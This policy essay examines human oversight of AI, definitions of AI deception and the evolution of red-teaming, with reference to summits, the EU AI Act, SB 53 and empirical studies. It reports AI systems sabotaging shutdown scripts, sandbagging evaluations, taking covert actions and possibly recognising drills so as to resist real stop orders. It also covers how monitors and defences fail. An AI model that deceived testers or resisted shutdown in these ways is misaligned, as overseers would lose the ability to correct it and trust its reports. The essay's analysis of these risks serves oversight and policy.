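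The ministers did not say who must have this capacity, how quickly it must work or how anyone would test it. They also named it only as an example of an appropriate safeguard, so a developer could choose other safeguards and still act consistently with the statement.

### A benefits office that reviews every refusal

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI agent to prepare decisions on housing support. An officer reads every proposed refusal and can change it. Applicants receive reasons and can appeal to a human. The office does everything paragraph 6(k) suggests.

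The officer has authority over the refusals but not over the agent, which can also edit the office's database, send emails and start copies of itself when the office is busy. If the agent deletes log entries because logging slows it down, no applicant receives a decision about the deletion, and the officer receives nothing to review.

The officer also relies on the agent's summary of each case. If the agent is honest but makes mistakes, a careful officer will notice some of them. A misaligned agent could write summaries that pass inspection, and reading them more carefully would not help much unless the officer had another source of information. A tribunal can reverse a refusal on appeal three weeks later, but it cannot retrieve copies of a system that have left the office's servers by then.

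Article 14 narrows this gap by requiring a means of interruption. It does not mention resistance by the system, though one could argue that a system which might disable its own stop button cannot be "effectively overseen" and so breaches the article. The article also covers only high-risk uses, so an agent that writes software for an online shop would usually fall outside it, even if the agent might try to avoid being switched off.

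Being able to shut down a system also doesn't ensure that anyone reviews its individual decisions. A bank may be able to shut down its credit model immediately and still refuse loans unfairly for years because nobody examines the refusals.

### What Washington and Beijing said in November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to China's official account, quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) contrasts their approaches and reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

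"Always under human control" is therefore China's phrase, not a joint one. In Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus* (2026), the French version of the Chinese account, the sentence is part of what Xi told Trump. In the same account, the two sides agree to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", so it separates Xi's proposals from agreements. The phrase was not new. It is in the headline of Stan's report on the leaders' talks in September, *‘Always under human control’* (2026), and China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 contains nearly the same words.

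The 2023 initiative follows the phrase with a call for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, which suggests the ability to correct or stop a system. Chinese companies have begun to test for something similar. According to Thorbecke, DeepSeek commissioned outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. She also points out that Beijing has its own reason to restrain autonomous machines, since they might threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. The phrase does not specify which humans should be in control.

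A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account of an agreement on military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that the leaders agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term both leaders had agreed to use in September, according to the White House statement in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xinhua's French account still uses "intelligence artificielle".

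Bessent gave two standards in one sentence, first referring to "any" military decision and then saying that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Under the narrower standard, a drone could presumably decide on its own to attack a single vehicle, if nobody regarded that as major. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control". An officer who approves a plan in the morning is involved in an attack that software carries out in the evening, even if the situation has changed by then.

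According to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026), no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Bessent's recollection may well reflect what the leaders said to each other, but for now it is all that other governments can quote.

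The two countries did better in November 2024. The White House wrote that Presidents Biden and Xi had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's official summary included the same point. The sentence uses the word "control" and covers only one decision, which very few people can take. In The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called this a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start. He said that neither country had been about to give AI the decision, which must have made agreement easier.

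The 2024 statement is clearer than anything from Shenzhen, but it also has a gap, since it covers the decision but not the information a leader would base it on. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was a false alarm. If an AI system filtered such warnings, a president could have full control of the decision and still be badly misled. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States went further, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. Neither country offered the other any means of verification in 2024.

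### How well people oversee AI in practice

All of this assumes that a person who can intervene will do so when it matters. The evidence is fairly discouraging, though most of it concerns the review of decisions.

In an experiment published in 2025, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some were advised by a system that discriminated, others by one designed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice, so their oversight did not filter out the discrimination. This is the most relevant study for European regulators because its setting is close to the one that Article 14 addresses.

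Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington reached a similar result in 2025. They asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without a biased recommendation, people chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases. The participants were not recruiters choosing their own colleagues, so real recruiters might take more care.

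Training does not reliably solve the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI, six written cases with advice from a chatbot. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half the doctors. These doctors' diagnostic accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, who received correct advice. The sample is small, and bad advice from a senior colleague might have done as much damage.

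Overseers may also lose the skills they need. In a 2025 study, researchers at four Polish endoscopy centres compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

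Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. Routine human review may therefore reduce accuracy in more tasks as AI systems improve. It may still be worth keeping, because people also want someone who can give reasons and take responsibility.

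There is less evidence about the use of force. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew very little about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew slightly more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off with greater knowledge. A short course on AI might therefore make an operator's decisions worse. However, the participants were members of the public working at a screen, so the findings may not apply to soldiers in combat.

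For autonomous agents, some of the best data come from actual use. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its requests for permission. This alone proves little, since most requests may have been harmless. In another 2026 analysis, the company found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. This is a reasonable way to oversee a fast system if users notice when to intervene and the system stops when they do.

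Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 trials, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) used four games between language models to study how well a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. They measured skill with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%. They estimated that, with a gap of that size and a chain of intermediate overseers, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game but only 10% of the time when the task was to find malicious code. The games are simplified, but the results are worrying for anyone who relies on human review of systems that are better than people at the task.

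### What a measurable requirement would contain

The United Nations scientific panel concluded in July 2026 that human oversight is "not operationalized as a measurable requirement". It found that AI agents lack concrete expectations about intervention, reversibility and accountability, especially where agents direct other agents. The panel also warned that adding a human reviewer at the end of a process, or even at every step, does not automatically improve results. It would assign people mainly to tasks that involve high uncertainty, context or ethical judgement, or that no program can yet check.

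Ben Green, who reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022, proposed requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. This is quite feasible for decisions about people. Airport security services already insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A benefits office could slip known errors into its officers' caseload and record how many they catch.

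It would also have to count the correct decisions that officers wrongly overturn. For a yes-or-no decision, the error rate after review is

error after review = e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f

where e is the system's error rate, d is the share of errors that reviewers catch and f is the share of correct decisions that they overturn. Suppose that the system gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, and that reviewers catch 60% of the errors but overturn 5% of the correct decisions. They fix 300 cases and spoil 475, which leaves 675 errors instead of 500. With these numbers, review improves accuracy only if f is below about 3.2%. A rule that merely requires a reviewer cannot distinguish the two situations.

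A comparable test for the use of force could measure how often crews reject false targets in realistic exercises, and how much time and independent information they have. A government might publish the minimum time it allows for a decision without revealing much about its weapons. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has offered anything like this for the agreement Bessent described.

Measuring the ability to stop an agent would require drills. An operator could issue stop orders at random moments and record how long the agent and any copies took to halt, and what share of their recent actions people could reverse. Even if an agent obeyed all of 1,000 stop orders, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company running a million sessions a day would have about 3,000 failures if it had to stop every session.

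This calculation also assumes that the agent behaves in drills as it does at other times. Unlike a credit model, which cannot detect that an error in the caseload is a test of its reviewer, an agent may recognise drills, obey in every one and still resist a real order. Operators therefore need a way to stop the agent without its cooperation, such as revoking its credentials or cutting power to its servers, and they can test that separately.

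## Deception: content that misleads the public and systems that mislead their overseers

Texts on AI risk use "deception" in two senses, sometimes in the same document. AI researchers use it for a system that misleads the people who run it about what it will do, such as an agent that obeys every stop order in tests but ignores a real one. Governments have more often worried about deceptive content, which people make with AI to mislead an audience. The two meanings lead to different duties for different people.

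### What makes a system's falsehood deceptive

Under the UN panel's definition, a system is deceptive only if it systematically misleads others about itself. The word "systematically" matters because language models often make false statements, and most of these are mistakes. A model that gets 60% of chemistry questions wrong in every setting is bad at chemistry. If it gets 60% wrong only after reading that high scorers will be retrained, its errors depend on what the testers will do with the answers, which is hard to explain as a lack of knowledge.

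Testers therefore have to compare at least two conditions. Apollo Research did this in December 2024 with multiplication problems. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet normally solved 99% of them, but only 34% after reading in a document that very good results would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skills. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

Researchers disagree about whether a system must intend to mislead for its behaviour to count as deception. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2023) require intention, but define it through behaviour so that an experimenter can test for it. Roughly, a system intends an effect if it would have acted differently had that effect been certain to happen anyway. For example, a model that fails a test to stay in service should answer correctly once it learns that it will stay in service whatever its score. Peter Park and colleagues,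 in their survey of AI deception, leave open whether a system literally has beliefs or aims.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute objected in 2025 that much of this research relies on anecdotes, lacks proper controls and attributes human motives to models without justification. They compared it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into the animals' signs. The point about motives is hard to dismiss, since a model trained on human writing may produce a sentence about wanting to survive because stories about AI contain many such sentences. The point is weaker against a result like Apollo's, where the score changed with the stated consequences, whatever the reason.

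Regulators have dealt with deceptive systems before without having to establish what the systems intended. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution during it. The comparison is imperfect, because Volkswagen's own engineers were behind the software, whereas a sandbagging model may mislead its own developer. But it suggests that intention matters mostly for deciding who is to blame. If a company instructs its model to fail a test of dangerous skills, the UN panel's definition still counts the system as deceptive, but a prosecutor would focus on the company.

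The EU's definition doesn't mention intention either. The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others", including when a model detects an evaluation and underperforms. This is very similar to Park and colleagues' wording but leaves out their condition that the false beliefs serve some outcome other than the truth. Without that condition, a chatbot that gives every user the same outdated tax rate would meet the definition. The drafters probably didn't want this, since they list a tendency to "hallucinate" separately from a tendency to deceive.

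### Two experiments from 2025

In September 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues, mainly from Apollo Research and OpenAI, published tests for what they called covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. They used 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated settings. In one, a model taking a chemistry test could discover that scoring too high would prevent its deployment. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases overall, and the smaller o4-mini in 8.7%. After the researchers trained both models to reason about explicit rules against covert actions, the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%.

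These figures don't measure how often the models take covert actions in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the settings to provoke them. The lower figures may also partly reflect the models recognising tests rather than becoming more honest. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions.

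In a December 2025 study, Jordan Taylor and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether investigators can catch a sandbagging model. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those but couldn't do so reliably. Examining the models' answers failed because the underperformers imitated weaker models convincingly. Measuring internal activations was more promising but produced false alarms. Further training worked best, and a single correct demonstration was enough to restore full performance. But training sometimes improved the other models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Because the researchers built in the sandbagging themselves, the study is good evidence about detection but not about how often models underperform unprompted.

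### From Bletchley to the UN panel

The Bletchley Declaration mentions deceptive content in the same paragraph as everyday concerns such as privacy and bias. It discusses control of frontier AI in the next paragraph, without connecting it to deception. It proposes no specific remedies for deceptive content.

In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, which promotes tools, "such as watermarking or labelling", that help users to "identify information manipulation" and find out where digital content came from. The paragraph on these tools, 6(g), also calls for more media and information literacy, but it doesn't use the word "deception". The commitment is very weak, because the Assembly only encourages states to encourage the development of such tools, and labelling is to happen only where "technically feasible and appropriate".

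Knowing where content came from also doesn't tell people whether it is true. A genuine photograph of a flood becomes misleading if someone gives it the wrong date, while an AI-generated drawing in a school textbook may mislead nobody. Literacy helps with the photograph, and states said more about literacy in the Global Digital Compact six months later. The passage in *Information Integrity*, a page from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, includes support for independent media and curricula that teach people to interact critically with content.

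At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers instead used "deception" to mean a model misleading its overseers. In paragraph 1.4 of their statement, they recognised severe risks from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", including through "manipulation and deception". They wanted more empirical data and appropriate safeguards, and the paragraph contains nothing about labels. The change in meaning probably reflects the paragraph's subject, which is highly autonomous systems. A different set of governments does not explain it, since 25 of the 27 countries that signed at Seoul had also signed at Bletchley.

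"Capability or propensity" is a useful distinction. Testers measure capability by asking a model to deceive and seeing how well it does, and propensity by giving it an opportunity and seeing whether it deceives without being asked. A model could lie very well on request and almost never lie otherwise. The distinction is missing from *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI*, the press release from the UK Government, which co-chaired the summit with South Korea. The release refers to AI's "ability" and "capability" to evade oversight but leaves out "propensity". "Manipulation" is also ambiguous, because in paragraph 1.2 of the ministers' statement it means something that attackers do to a model.

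The United Nations panel discusses both kinds of deception in its July 2026 report. It defines deception by a system in section 2.1, in a list of reasons why AI is hard to test, and says such deception is "increasingly observed in practice". The source it cites for this is a survey by Park and colleagues, which was published in a journal in 2024 and so cannot show a trend up to 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, also refers to "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour" in the United Nations' press release.

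The panel discusses deepfakes and political persuasion in section 3.5, on human rights, information and democracy, where it mostly uses the words "persuasion" and "manipulation". It doesn't separate the two meanings of "deception" perfectly. Section 2.7 describes fakes as "deceptively manipulated information", and section 3.4 lists "AI-initiated deception" as a risk. The adjective "AI-initiated" would be unnecessary if everyone already understood "deception" to mean something that systems do.

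### Deception in binding rules

The EU AI Act bans systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Its drafters first proposed banning only subliminal techniques. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that, after amendments from the European Parliament, the ban also covered deceptive techniques and systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if nobody intended it. The word "purposefully" stayed in the text, so it is still somewhat unclear how much intention the law requires.

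The ban requires more than a false belief, unlike the researchers' definitions. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, describes deceiving people as nudging them into decisions in a way that impairs their free choice. The ban could cover a chatbot that talks a pensioner into a fraudulent investment, but not one that falsely tells her it has checked its sources, unless she acted on this with serious consequences. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* confirm that a chatbot can itself use deceptive techniques, and call for its provider to build in reasonable safeguards before selling it.

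The ban probably does not cover sandbagging, though it might seem to on a literal reading. An engineer who releases a dangerous model because it hid its capabilities has made a decision she would not otherwise have made, and serious harm may follow. But the Act does not apply to testing before a system reaches the market, and it would be odd to fine a company for being deceived by its own model. The European Commission also wants the bans read narrowly because violations carry the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

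Article 50 of the Act deals with deceptive content. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must put machine-readable marks on generated or manipulated output. Those who publish deepfakes must label them. The aim, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* (2026), is to reduce "the risks of deception and manipulation". The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, though SAIG, a website that explains the article, reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. An unlabelled deepfake may also count as a deceptive technique under the ban.

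The EU Code of Practice covers both meanings, but under different risks. Under "harmful manipulation", deception is a means of distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". Under "loss of control", it is a possible cause. The Code also requires tests to use up-to-date methods to minimise "model deception during model evaluations (e.g. sandbagging)". The European Commission names fine-tuning as one such method, and Taylor and colleagues' results suggest this was a good choice.

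California's SB 53 has the narrowest rule. An incident counts if a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" (California State Assembly). The conduct must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

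The exception for evaluations is sensible because developers would otherwise have to report the success of their own experiments. Schoen and colleagues' tests would be exempt. Sandbagging in an ordinary chemistry test probably would not be, because nobody designed that test to elicit deception. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) omits the exception from its summary, so a reader who relied on that summary alone might expect far more reports. The clause also doesn't cover deception of customers, such as a coding agent falsely telling a user that it has run all the tests, because this doesn't subvert the developer's controls.

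| Rule | What it covers | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Deceptive techniques that distort decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | Providers and organisations using the system | Not sell or use such a system |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI-generated or manipulated content, even if it misleads nobody | Providers and those who publish the content | Mark or label it |
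| EU Code, harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers | Developers that sign the Code | Assess and reduce the risk |
| EU Code, model evaluations | Models that mislead their testers | Developers that sign the Code | Use methods that bring out hidden capabilities |
| SB 53 | Models that deceive their developer to escape controls, if this shows increased catastrophic risk | Developers of frontier models | Report the incident to the state |

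### Why the remedies do not transfer

A watermark shows where content came from. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a program uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary before each new word and makes the model favour one part, the "green" words. If the division is into halves, about half the words in ordinary text are green. A detector counts them and calculates

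z = (g − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

where T is the number of words and g the number of green ones. For a 200-word text with 130 green words, z is about 4.2. Text without the watermark would score that high by chance only about once in 90,000 cases.

Now suppose that the 200 words are a model's deliberately wrong answers in a chemistry test. The watermark, even if it works perfectly, proves only that the model wrote them, which the testers already know. To find out whether the model could have done better, they need to compare its answers under different conditions, train it further or examine its internal activations.

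Tests for sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities from testers, do not protect voters from election deepfakes. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the primary. A political consultant, Steve Kramer, had commissioned the recording, and the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. The voice-cloning software did what its user wanted and hid none of its abilities, so there was no sandbagging for a test to detect.

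The two overlap somewhat if provenance is understood more broadly. A tamper-proof log of an agent's actions lets an overseer check the agent's account of what it did, much as a signature lets a newspaper check the origin of a photograph. But paragraph 6(g) is about digital content that reaches users, and a state could follow it fully without anyone keeping such a log.

### One problem or two

Some researchers think the two kinds of deception belong together because both damage people's ability to know what is true. Owain Evans and colleagues argued in 2021 for standards of truthfulness that apply to AI systems on any topic. Park and colleagues, in their survey of AI deception, discuss fraud and election tampering alongside loss of control as risks. They recommend strict risk assessment for systems capable of deception and laws requiring companies to disclose when people are dealing with a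 bot.

One argument for this view is that misleading an overseer can also mislead the public. If a model hides its knowledge of pathogens, its developer may publish a safety report saying in good faith that the model has no such knowledge. Journalists, customers and legislators then believe something false, although no person has lied to them, and labels on the model's output would not have alerted anyone.

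Critics can accept all of this and still object to putting both kinds of deception in one category. Both can damage trust, but labels on AI-generated content do not stop a model from misleading its overseers. A government that treats "AI deception" as one problem might introduce labels, announce that it has dealt with deception and leave the testing of models unchanged. Another reason for caution comes from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who examined 78 cases of AI use in elections in 2024 and found no intention to deceive in half of them. In the other half, they thought that people could often have made similar content cheaply without AI. If they are right, much of the problem of deceptive content is about politics and audiences, and better control of AI systems would not solve it.

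The hardest case for the critics is a chatbot that itself misleads the public. The United Nations panel reports that additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and that 15% to 40% of the claims from models trained this way were likely to be misinformation. The false claims were as persuasive as the true ones. In one laboratory study, such a model shifted the views of opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. That is weak evidence of how they would vote months later, but a campaign could run such a chatbot without a human writing the individual falsehoods.

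Such a chatbot is deceptive under the EU Code's broader definition but not in the panel's sense, because its claims concern taxes or immigration and not its own capabilities. Article 50 requires the provider to make sure voters know they are talking to an AI system, but this does not correct the claims. The ban on deceptive techniques applies only if a changed vote is a significant harm, and SB 53's clause doesn't apply because the chatbot misleads voters and not its developer. The researchers' methods could help with this kind of public misinformation. An evaluator with access to the model's internal activations might be able to tell whether the model represents its claims as false, which would distinguish deception from error. This is a good reason to study the two kinds of deception together, even if legislators need to write separate duties for them.

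## Red-teaming: from simulated attack to general testing

Since 2023, governments and companies have often promised to use "red-teaming" to test whether an AI model has hidden dangerous skills or helps users harm others. In military exercises and computer security, red-teaming means a simulated attack by people playing a particular enemy. In AI policy, it can mean almost any organised search for faults, including a session where diplomats check a chatbot for sexist answers.

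### People who play the enemy

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice to the Prussian army's tactical war games in the early 19th century. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military formally used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, when the red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and the "blue team" represented the United States. The meaning later widened within the army. After intelligence failures in Iraq, the US Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, that teaches officers to question the assumptions behind their own side's plans, which requires no simulated battle.

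The 2002 war game Millennium Challenge shows why a red team has to be independent. The retired general Paul Van Riper led the red team, which played the forces of an unnamed Gulf state. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so the Americans could not intercept them, and sank 16 warships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do next, and he gave up his command in protest. The Americans won, but their victory was poor evidence of how they would do against an enemy free to choose its own methods.

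Computer security kept both the simulated adversary and the element of surprise. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a red team as security experts, members of the organisation or both, who deliberately attack its systems and practices within limits that prevent lasting damage. The team needs to be independent only of the defenders, so it can consist of the company's own employees. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a criminal gang could reach its payment system. The red team might send fake invoices to the accounts department and try any passwords it obtains. A few managers know about the exercise, but the security staff do not. After six weeks, the bank learns whether the gang would have got in and how long the security staff would have taken to notice.

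### What changed when AI developers took up the word

The same 2018 report suggested red-teaming AI systems, and developers adopted the word widely in 2022. That February, Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, had one language model write questions for another and used a classifier to find tens of thousands of offensive replies. In August, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published 38,961 attacks in which 324 crowdworkers tried to get models to say harmful things in conversation.

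Neither study had a defender to surprise, because the target was a model and not an organisation with security staff. The adversary was also unclear, since someone who draws an insult from a chatbot may be a harasser, a bored teenager or a person who asked an innocent question. This adaptation was sensible because a model can do harm without an attacker, but it removed two of the features that had distinguished red-teaming from other kinds of testing.

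The term soon reached the general public. At the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, visitors tested chatbots from several companies in an event that the White House supported. Chowdhury, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) report in *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, a playbook published by UNESCO, that the event produced 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations. Axios reported in *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves* (2023) that AI red-teaming now included any programme that lets users see which prompts produce bad outputs.

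*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites a systematic review which found that AI red teams and computer-security red teams now mostly work independently, with their own researchers, conferences and resources. The paper recommends treating AI red-teaming as a specialised form of the older practice, partly so that AI teams also examine the ordinary software around a model. For example, if a bank's chatbot reveals a stranger's balance because the database lets it read every account, training the model to refuse such requests will not fix the database's permissions.

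### What makes an exercise informative

The term "red-teaming" leaves open choices that affect how much anyone learns from an exercise. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* proposes that organisers specify what they are testing, which threat and vulnerability they have in mind, and how they will judge success. Readers of the results also need to know who the testers were, what access they had, how long they worked and who saw their findings.

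Testers' expertise matters because most visitors to a hacker convention, unlike a chemist, could not recognise a workable recipe for a nerve agent. Access also matters because a tester who can only type into a chat window tests the model and its filters together, and may be unable to tell which one blocked a request. A tester with the model's weights can train the refusals away, as someone who stole the weights could, and see what the model can do without them.

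A defence that passes one test can fail another if the attackers put in more time and effort. In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences against attacks on language models. In the original published tests, attacks on most of these defences had almost never succeeded. In the retest, attackers who adapted their methods to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time, and the more than 500 human participants in a competition defeated all 12. The original tests were honest, but the testers had not tried as hard as a determined attacker would.

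If only the developer sees the red-teaming findings, it can fix the faults, but a regulator learns at most that testing took place and cannot act on the findings.

### From the executive order to the General Assembly

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* of 30 October 2023 gave an influential official definition of AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often in collaboration with the developers. Dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" do this testing, and the flaws they look for include discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour. The words "most often" allow a test to qualify without a dedicated team or an adversary, and collaboration with the developer leaves little room for surprise.

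The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* noted the change at the time, pointing out that the definition was not limited to security and arguably included automated scanning and bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report faults. The Center warned against conflating these methods, because each works differently and none can replace the others. The distinction mattered in practice because the order required developers of powerful models to report the results of red-team tests to the government.

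That duty ended when President Trump revoked the order, but part of the definition remains in NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming*. The entry keeps the sentence about structured testing but omits the one about adversarial methods, so it could describe almost any well-organised test.

On the day Biden signed the order, the G7 countries published the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. It calls for internal and independent external testing through a combination of methods, "such as red-teaming". The code does not define the term, but it treats red-teaming as one method among several, which is difficult to do under the American definition. Under the code, developers should also publish the results of red-teaming they used to decide whether a system was ready to leave development.

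The companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised "internal and external red-teaming" for "severe and novel threats". This is narrower than the White House commitments of July 2023, which also covered societal risks. A company that tests only for sexist answers would probably not keep the Seoul promise. "External" is also weaker than the Hiroshima code's "independent external", since it includes a contractor who needs the developer's permission to publish anything.

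EU legislators preferred the term "adversarial testing". Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. An annex gives red-teaming as an example of adversarial testing. In Chowdhury and colleagues' glossary, by contrast, adversarial testing is a specialised form of red-teaming in which testers intentionally bypass security barriers. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot can therefore count as red-teaming for UNESCO's purposes without being adversarial testing under the Act.

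The two paragraphs of UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 that deal most directly with finding faults do not mention red-teaming, and a state could follow both without anyone simulating an attack. Paragraph 6(b) encourages measures, which should also promote innovation, for "evaluation, testing, prevention and mitigation of vulnerabilities and risks" before deployment. Paragraph 6(c) encourages feedback mechanisms through which "end-users and third parties" can report technical vulnerabilities and, as appropriate, misuses and incidents.

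The draft of 11 March 2024, ten days before adoption, already has both paragraphs without the word "red-teaming". Negotiators may have struck it out earlier, since the United States led the resolution less than five months after Biden's order. Only the informal versions that delegations exchanged before 11 March, or their own recollections, could show whether anyone proposed the word and anyone else objected.

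In paragraph 6(c), the Assembly went further than the White House by recognising that useful reports can come from people whom no developer has invited. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy had complained that the White House order did not mention independent researchers. The Center also found it unclear whether people who test a model's guardrails have the legal protections available to those who look for security holes in good faith. Paragraph 6(c) does not provide such protection.

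### Testing for social harms

UNESCO extended red-teaming to gender-based harm. To mark the International Day for the Elimination of Violence against Women, it held an exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs such tests. Senior diplomats and UNESCO staff looked for stereotypes in generative models and for ways people could use them to abuse women online. Humane Intelligence's platform kept the participants and the model anonymous. The playbook based on the exercise does not report how many people took part or how often the models failed, so it is better evidence of the method than of the results.

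Chowdhury and colleagues illustrate the method with two examples. In one, a tester asks a model to assess two mathematics students with identical records. The model writes that David has "the potential to excel further", and that Chineme, a young woman, has potential "if given opportunity to build confidence". Chowdhury and colleagues see a possible gender bias in this difference. However, it could also be due to chance, because a model's wording varies between answers, or to the students' apparent ethnicity, because Chineme is a Nigerian name. A tester would have to repeat the comparison with many names to separate these causes. The playbook warns that one biased answer does not show that the whole system is flawed.

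In the other example, the tester plays a harasser who wants insults about a woman journalist in several languages. This is much closer to the security meaning, because an adversary with a definite aim tries to get around safeguards.

Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, ran a larger exercise with Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came from nine Asia-Pacific countries to look for cultural bias in four models. They worked in English and a regional language, and flagged 2,209 answers, of which trained annotators accepted 1,335 as harmful. Another 308 people took part online, and annotators accepted 1,887 of their 3,104 submissions. One tester asked in Hindi where in India a neighbour was from if they cooked very smelly food, and the model answered "Uttar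 Pradesh".

IMDA wanted its red-teaming to show how models behave in everyday use, so it told the experts to act as ordinary users and not as attackers. In 86.1% of the accepted cases from the in-person challenge, a single prompt was enough to produce the biased answer. A simulated attack might have missed this, because attackers look for what a model does under pressure.

The comparison between languages is less convincing. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted cases, which IMDA takes as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. But this is a share of the successes, not a failure rate, and if testers wrote about 70% of their prompts in their own language, equally good safeguards would produce much the same figure. IMDA acknowledges that the testers' language skills influenced the result, and that some prompts forced the model to choose between two groups, so it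 may simply have picked the one mentioned first.

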